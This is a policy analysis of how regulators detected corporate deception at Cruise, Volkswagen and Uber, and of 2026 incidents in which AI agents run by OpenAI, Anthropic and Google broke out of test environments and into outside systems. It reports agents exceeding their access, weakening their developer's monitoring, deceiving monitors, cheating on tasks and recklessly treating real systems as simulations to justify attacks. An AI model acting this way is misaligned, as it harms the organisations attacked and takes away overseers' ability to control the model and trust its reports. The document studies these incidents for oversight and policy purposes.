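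On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise briefs officials without mentioning the dragging. NHTSA receives the full video, and a written report that leaves the dragging out |
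| 11 October | Cruise's ten-day report to NHTSA leaves it out again |
| 19 October | The commission receives the full video, two weeks after asking for information |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 3 November | Cruise describes the dragging in a report to NHTSA for the first time |
| June 2024 | The commission imposes a penalty of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to a consent order with NHTSA and a penalty of $1.5 million |
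| November 2024 | Cruise admits a criminal charge, agrees to a fine of $500,000 and avoids trial if it keeps to the terms |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding the robotaxi business |

NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had asked Cruise to provide. The California DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise partly under a rule against misrepresenting safety information, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). On the day of the suspension, Cruise said in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called this misleading because the commission had gone 15 days without a full account.

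### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the commission, drew on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former staff and contractors. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the briefings on 3 October. Those who met officials planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. In three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and the Cruise staff still did not mention the dragging. The report blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had deliberately tried to mislead them.

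Ten months later Cruise admitted to a much more serious version of events, in which it provided a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the agreement. A company may admit a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission does not settle what each employee intended. Quinn Emanuel's account is also limited, because the firm was working for the companies under investigation and did not interview any of the regulators.

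The difference matters because the commission relied on Quinn Emanuel's report. San Francisco's transport agency had asked for an independent investigation, but the commission declined to carry one out, according to SFist (2024). The commission settled with Cruise five months before the company admitted the criminal charge.

### Small fines and a lost permit

The commission's penalty was $7,500 for each of the 15 days, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum. Cruise had first offered $75,000. The commission's 2023 ruling had also cited a law that allows penalties of up to $100,000 a day against public utilities. If that law had applied to Cruise, the maximum for 15 days would have been $1.5 million.

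The three government penalties total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman. The robotaxi business had lost more than $10 billion since 2016, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* (2024), so its average daily loss was larger than the three penalties combined.

Losing the permits did far more harm. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all its cars. Nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, and the company cut 24% of its staff, according to Carscoops. GM reduced its spending on Cruise by about $1 billion in 2024. *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* reports that GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding when it gave up on robotaxis. The cover-up therefore cannot explain the whole collapse, and a business with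 such heavy losses might have closed anyway.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and progress towards its own safety benchmarks. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. Cruise's agreement with prosecutors required a safety compliance programme and annual progress reports for three years. GM ended the robotaxi service less than three months after the consent order took effect, which left little time to judge whether these requirements worked.

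### How each deception came to light

| | Volkswagen | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exposed it | Road measurements by a university | Employees who spoke to journalists | Video that a regulator requested |
| Time until outsiders had the key evidence | About five years | Two years and three months | 1 to 17 days, depending on the agency |
| Government penalties | $4.3 billion | None in Portland | $2.1 million |
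| Main cost to the business | Dealing with the cars already sold | A licence dispute in London | Loss of its permits |

Cruise's omission came out fastest because the car had recorded the crash and officials could ask for the recording. If NHTSA had received only the written reports, it would have read that the car hit a pedestrian and stopped. The US state laws on frontier models leave officials in a similar position, relying largely on what companies write. But a recording is useful only if officials know it exists and watch it. The utilities commission asked for information three days after the crash and waited two weeks for the video.

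The researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars could measure exhaust emissions without a recording or the company's cooperation, because anyone can buy or borrow a car and drive it. Outsiders cannot run similar tests on an AI model that its developer uses only internally.

In Portland, outsiders could see that drivers were cancelling rides, but they couldn't tell why until employees revealed the deception, since drivers cancel for many reasons. Employees are probably also the most likely source of evidence that a company is deceiving regulators about a privately held AI model, because outsiders have nothing to measure and officials may not know which records to request.

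Withholding permission also had more effect than fines in two of the cases. Volkswagen confessed when regulators withheld approval for its next models, and Cruise had to stop its service within weeks of the crash. Among the AI rules now in force, only China's give officials similar power over a company before it releases a system.

### Deceptions that nobody caught

These three cases don't show how often other companies deceive regulators or which detection method works best, because a deception stays unknown if it leaves no trace outside the company and no employee reports it.

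Portland's investigation gives a rough idea of how uncertain regulators can be about whether companies are deceiving them. The bureau surveyed 60 agencies that oversee ride-hailing, and 17 replied. Seven had suspected a company of using software to obstruct inspectors, but only four said they had evidence. Agencies with suspicions may have been more likely to reply, while others may have been deceived without noticing. Seven of the 17 collected data from the companies, and only two of those said they could check it.

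People at all three companies also knew what officials had not been told. Volkswagen's engineers and Uber's staff knew about the software, and Cruise's employees had discussed the dragging. There might be no such witnesses to the unintended defeat devices that Ferrara describes in AI models. If nobody at the company had noticed the behaviour, there would be no incriminating emails and no employee who could warn a regulator.

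## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the first official actions

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, in several cases while the companies were testing the models' hacking skills. Employees at Volkswagen, Uber and Cruise had known things that regulators didn't, but some of the AI incidents went unnoticed for months even inside the company responsible. The EU has since sent formal questions and California has sued OpenAI, but by early December neither had fined a developer over an incident.

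### Who knew what, and when

The best-known attack began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. More than 700 took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, which gives investigators a second account to compare with OpenAI's. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July.

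An earlier incident took much longer to come out. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia had no law requiring frontier developers to report such incidents. A reporting deadline like California's would not have helped if OpenAI discovered the breach only in September.

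The European Commission heard about other incidents much sooner. Its officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems. Anthropic finds out in August |
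| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic will report in July |
| June | An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal |
| 9 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that attack |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its old test runs and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic starts to notify the organisations affected |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
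| September | Australia learns of the June breach, and California subpoenas OpenAI |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Other developers have had similar accidents. On 18 September, Google said that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also mentioned incidents at Meta and at independent evaluators (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

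The total number of OpenAI incidents is uncertain. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in November that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The two figures may not count the same things. Bonta's figure also doesn't show how many of the 80 incidents the state learned of from OpenAI and how many it found in other ways. If most of the other 60 or so came from confidential reports, the state knows far more than the public does. OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's own monitoring.

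### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

Anthropic started looking for incidents because OpenAI had announced one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. Four of the break-ins were at the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

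The review began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, and contacted the three organisations. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious incident, a model had gained access to several hundred rows of an organisation's live data.

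The earliest incident happened in April, so Anthropic held the evidence for about three months before recognising it. The company accepts that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. A duty to keep logs would not have led to an earlier discovery, because Anthropic already kept them. But without the logs, it would probably never have found the incidents, and the two organisations might still not know about them.

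A small sample of the records would almost certainly have missed the incidents. Six of the 141,006 runs had problems, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of them (1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000). For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to sample about 55,000 runs. Even a random half of all the runs would have had only a 23% chance of including all three incidents, because two of them each occurred in a single run.

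Reviewers could improve these odds by first picking out the riskiest runs, but they may pick the wrong ones. In August, while collecting records for an outside review, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them, from January, contained a fourth incident, bringing the number of problem runs to seven. The first search had relied on an AI agent, partly because the company wanted to publish quickly.

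Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing transcripts from models in its own family, so an outside body would have good reason to repeat part of the work with different tools.

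### How full transcripts changed the explanation

The longer investigation also changed Anthropic's account of why the incidents happened. In July the company said they were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this.

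Researchers later restarted the models from various points in the saved transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, still attacked when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said.

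This experiment requires a record of everything the model had read and written up to the chosen point. With a log of only times, tools and results, the researchers could have seen the attack but could not have restarted the model. Most logging rules would allow a company to keep only the shorter log. The case also shows why a regulator shouldn't treat the first report of an incident as final. Anthropic published its first report within a week of finding the incidents, then revised both their number and cause in the following months.

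Even a full transcript can mislead its reader. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring tools would have caught the three main incidents. Tools that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But tools that review the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated.

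Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated that any of its models would behave this badly. The company has since simulated the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict how they would behave on the real internet.

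METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. It will have at least eight weeks, compared with six days for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Both sides would have to agree to an extension, though Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Laws that require government testing therefore need to specify who reports an incident that happens while the government is running the model. The US federal bills described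 earlier are mostly written as if the developer is running it.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or 29 August, according to Mondaq. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

One set of requests covered security, testing by outside evaluators, and how companies monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

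The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", but the Commission can fine a model provider that doesn't answer. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the leading companies that received the safety questions had replied by November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

Sources disagree about when the Office first asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies and from several Chinese ones. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also dates the questions to October. But Virkkunen said the Office sent its specific questions about the incidents on 6 November.

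The October reports may have described the August requests. In Dublin in October, Virkkunen said the requests had covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which quotes Euronews. The August safety questions covered the same subjects. If she was naming two of the August recipients for the first time, each company received one general request in August and, in November, one about the incidents. That would fit KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, which counts two requests to each company and says the replies arrived on 24 November. It would not explain why Bloomberg's sources remember October, though the Office may also have contacted the companies informally that month.

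### Incidents the Commission read about in the press

In the November questions, the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had sometimes learned of incidents from the press.

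This does not necessarily contradict what officials said in July. OpenAI and Anthropic could have told the Commission about the first few incidents but not later ones, and Virkkunen said she was also referring to other companies. She added that companies sometimes seem not to know what their agents are doing. Anthropic, for example, didn't find its fourth incident until August, so it could not have reported it in July.

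Virkkunen said that companies must always report an incident, but Article 55 covers only serious ones. The Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, though the companies could still argue about what makes a breach serious. They may therefore have broken no reporting rule in some of the cases the Commission read about in newspapers.

The threat of a fine for a false answer should make the November replies more reliable than a press release, but it does less to ensure that they are complete. If OpenAI reported 80 incidents when a better search would have found 100, the Commission could fine it only after showing that it had been at least negligent. The Commission could ask both companies how they searched, how many records they covered and how many they had already deleted. Officials could check part of Anthropic's answer against its published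 figures, but they would have no way to check an answer that gave only a total.

On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies, and two days later *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no further decision. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. Bloomberg also noted that the investigations could increase tension with the United States, since Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

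### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

The case against OpenAI or Anthropic could fail because the Act may not apply to the attacks. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market, and the attacks happened during tests. According to Hardwareluxx, several legal experts therefore think the Act does not cover the attacks.

A Commission official took the opposite view in comments to Euronews, which Punto Informatico quotes in Italian. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. This explains why the Office wants to know which incidents happened in Europe. Under this reading, the Act might cover an escape that hit a company in Paris but not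 the same escape if it hit one in Melbourne.

The official's argument is sensible, because the exclusion seems designed for work that stays in a laboratory. But nothing in Article 2(8) ends the exclusion when a test goes wrong. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. A developer that thought its models were sealed off was not running a trial of that kind.

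The Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Bloomberg's sources. This argument doesn't depend on the escape. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from development as well as from use. The Commission also points out that companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. That duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply at all before a model's release.

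Lawyers for the companies could reply that Article 55 applies to providers, and that a company becomes a model's provider by putting it on the market. A company would then have to assess a model's development risks once it sold the model, but would have no such duty for an experimental model it never sold. The lawyers could also argue that the specific exclusion in Article 2(8) should prevail over a general reference to development.

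The Commission's second argument would be strongest for a model that the company later sold in the EU, because the Commission could then ask whether the company's risk assessment had considered an escape during testing. The argument would be much weaker for an internal prototype, such as the one that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face. A court could therefore find that the Act covers only one of the two OpenAI models, although both took part in the attack.

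Timing is another difficulty, because the attack on Hugging Face and the four Claude incidents happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The duties had applied to new models for a year by then, so the Commission could say that the companies already knew the rules. A company could still object to a fine for conduct that ended before anyone had the power to impose one. This objection would not protect a company that gave a false answer in November.

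The exclusion can also be defended on policy grounds. Developers test dangerous abilities before release so that they can design safeguards, and some might test less if every accident in a test could lead to a fine. But the exclusion could also let a developer keep its most capable models in "testing" for a long time while agents used them for real work. A duty to report escapes, without a fine for the escape itself, would address both concerns better than either side's reading of the current text. Courts have no power to add that duty to the Act, so it would require an amendment.

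### California's subpoena and lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. His office said known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions".

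OpenAI described its cooperation differently. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office to share information and would continue to do so. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI answered only some questions, or if the two sides disagree about what counts as an answer. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get answers, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents and sworn testimony from the other, and a judge can punish a refusal.

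California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight. The complaint describes models that fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive monitors, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

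Bonta bases the case on two old and broad areas of law, unfair competition and public nuisance. California's newer AI law, SB 53, would have been difficult to use because the Hugging Face attack did not meet its definition of a critical safety incident. The state could have tried to use SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but it would have had to show that OpenAI's promises concerned catastrophic risk as the law narrowly defines it.

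The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state generally has to show that it was likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a false statement and lost money, as a private plaintiff suing for fraud would. If OpenAI said that staff constantly watched its tests, but its own records show that nobody was watching during the escape, the state would have a fairly simple argument that the statement was likely to deceive the public.

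A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the whole community, such as river pollution or a blocked road. The claim suits the state's purpose because the state can act before the worst harm happens, and a court can order the defendant to remove the danger. It is the less certain of the two claims, however. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company does not interfere with a right of the whole community, and the state would have to convince the court that the risk of further attacks does. California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims, including one over lead paint, after which three manufacturers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

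### What $2,500 per violation could amount to

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a court impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation.

| What the court counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
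|---|---|---|
| Each incident in Bonta's figure | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent action that Hugging Face reconstructed | 17,600 | $44 million |
| Each of one million Californians who saw a misleading safety promise | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

The first method would produce a smaller maximum than SB 53's $1 million for a single violation. The second seems unlikely, because the law punishes business practices and the agents' individual actions were not separate practices. The third number is only an illustration, but California courts have counted large numbers of misleading statements as separate violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation, under this law and a companion law on advertising. A court may set the penalty well below the maximum, and the US Constitution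 forbids excessive fines.

This could make the claim about broken promises worth far more than the claim about the attack. It gives developers another reason to keep their public promises vague.

A court order could matter more than money to a company worried about its future products. A judge might, for example, require outside monitoring of risky tests or regular reports to the state. Cruise and Volkswagen both accepted such conditions after their cases. But a judge is poorly placed to decide how secure a test environment has to be and would depend on experts from each side.

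### OpenAI's reply and the price of disclosure

Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the Hugging Face incident the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour.

Other developers have also had incidents. Anthropic has distinguished its own from OpenAI's on the grounds that a configuration mistake had left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, while OpenAI's models had broken out of isolation. That distinction looks weaker since Anthropic revised its explanation. Similar accidents at competitors would not be much of a defence to a legal claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, but they would help more against a claim that its practices were unusually careless.

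Bonta's complaint cites as evidence OpenAI's own report about agents and monitoring, and a later research paper in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is legally dangerous. The Australian committee proposes to prevent this by barring regulators from using required reports as grounds for a penalty, although such a rule would also have taken away some of California's evidence.

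Companies also have an incentive to disclose incidents. Bonta says that OpenAI's lack of transparency is part of the problem, so silence did not keep the company out of court either. Outsiders already knew about the Hugging Face attack because the victim had its own records. Staying silent is more tempting when no victim has noticed an incident, and regulators most need companies to report those incidents.

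### Three dismissed safety researchers

Employees may know about such incidents, or about a flaw in the company's search for them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported that month.

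The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

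It is hard to judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what instructions they had. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control some of this information. For example, a description of an unrepaired security weakness could help an attacker, and an outside evaluator may not be authorised to see customers' data. But a company could also use a broad confidentiality policy to punish staff who tell an evaluator something embarrassing, and outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from legitimate enforcement.

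SB 53 might not protect an employee in this position, because it does not cover reports made to an outside evaluator such as METR. An employee who took the same concern to the Attorney General would have much stronger protection, but would have to formally accuse the employer. Employees usually talk to an evaluator much earlier, when they may only suspect that a test was misleading.

Anthropic's agreement with METR offers one way to avoid the problem. It permits employees to share confidential information with the investigators, so employees know in advance that they may speak. Laws that require audits or outside evaluation could include the same permission, so that employees wouldn't have to rely on the goodwill of the company under review.

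Even if the dismissals were fully justified, they could make other employees more cautious. The state was already investigating OpenAI at the time. In November Bonta's office publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, and former employees are among the people most likely to have it. They might still worry about the confidentiality agreements they signed, even though such agreements generally can't stop anyone from reporting a violation of the law to the authorities.

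### What case records can and cannot show

The records of these cases show that agents have left test environments, that the companies responsible sometimes failed to notice for months, and that two affected organisations had detected nothing. Outsiders can also use the records to check how particular rules work in practice, such as SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

The same records cannot show how often such incidents occur. In its first review, Anthropic found about one problem run in every 23,500, but those runs were hacking tests with the usual safeguards removed, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. No comparable number of runs is public for OpenAI, so its 80 incidents could represent a high rate or a low one.

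Comparing companies by their number of known incidents would be misleading, because a developer that searched 481 million transcripts and published four incidents may look worse than one that kept few records and found none. If regulators or customers reward the lower number, they will discourage careful searching. A regulator could compare companies fairly only if it also knew how many runs each company had, how many of those the company had searched, and how well its method found incidents that were already known. Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again, which was a limited test of its method.

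It is also too early to tell from these cases whether fines are a deterrent. The summer's incidents happened before the EU could fine model providers, and California's case has barely started. If fewer incidents are reported in 2027, the reason might be legal pressure, better test environments or better-behaved models, all of which are changing at once. Developers might also be reporting a smaller share of incidents.

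OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic to search its own records two days later, and it found three break-ins that nobody had known about. A confidential report to California's emergency office would not have prompted that search, because Anthropic would not have seen it.
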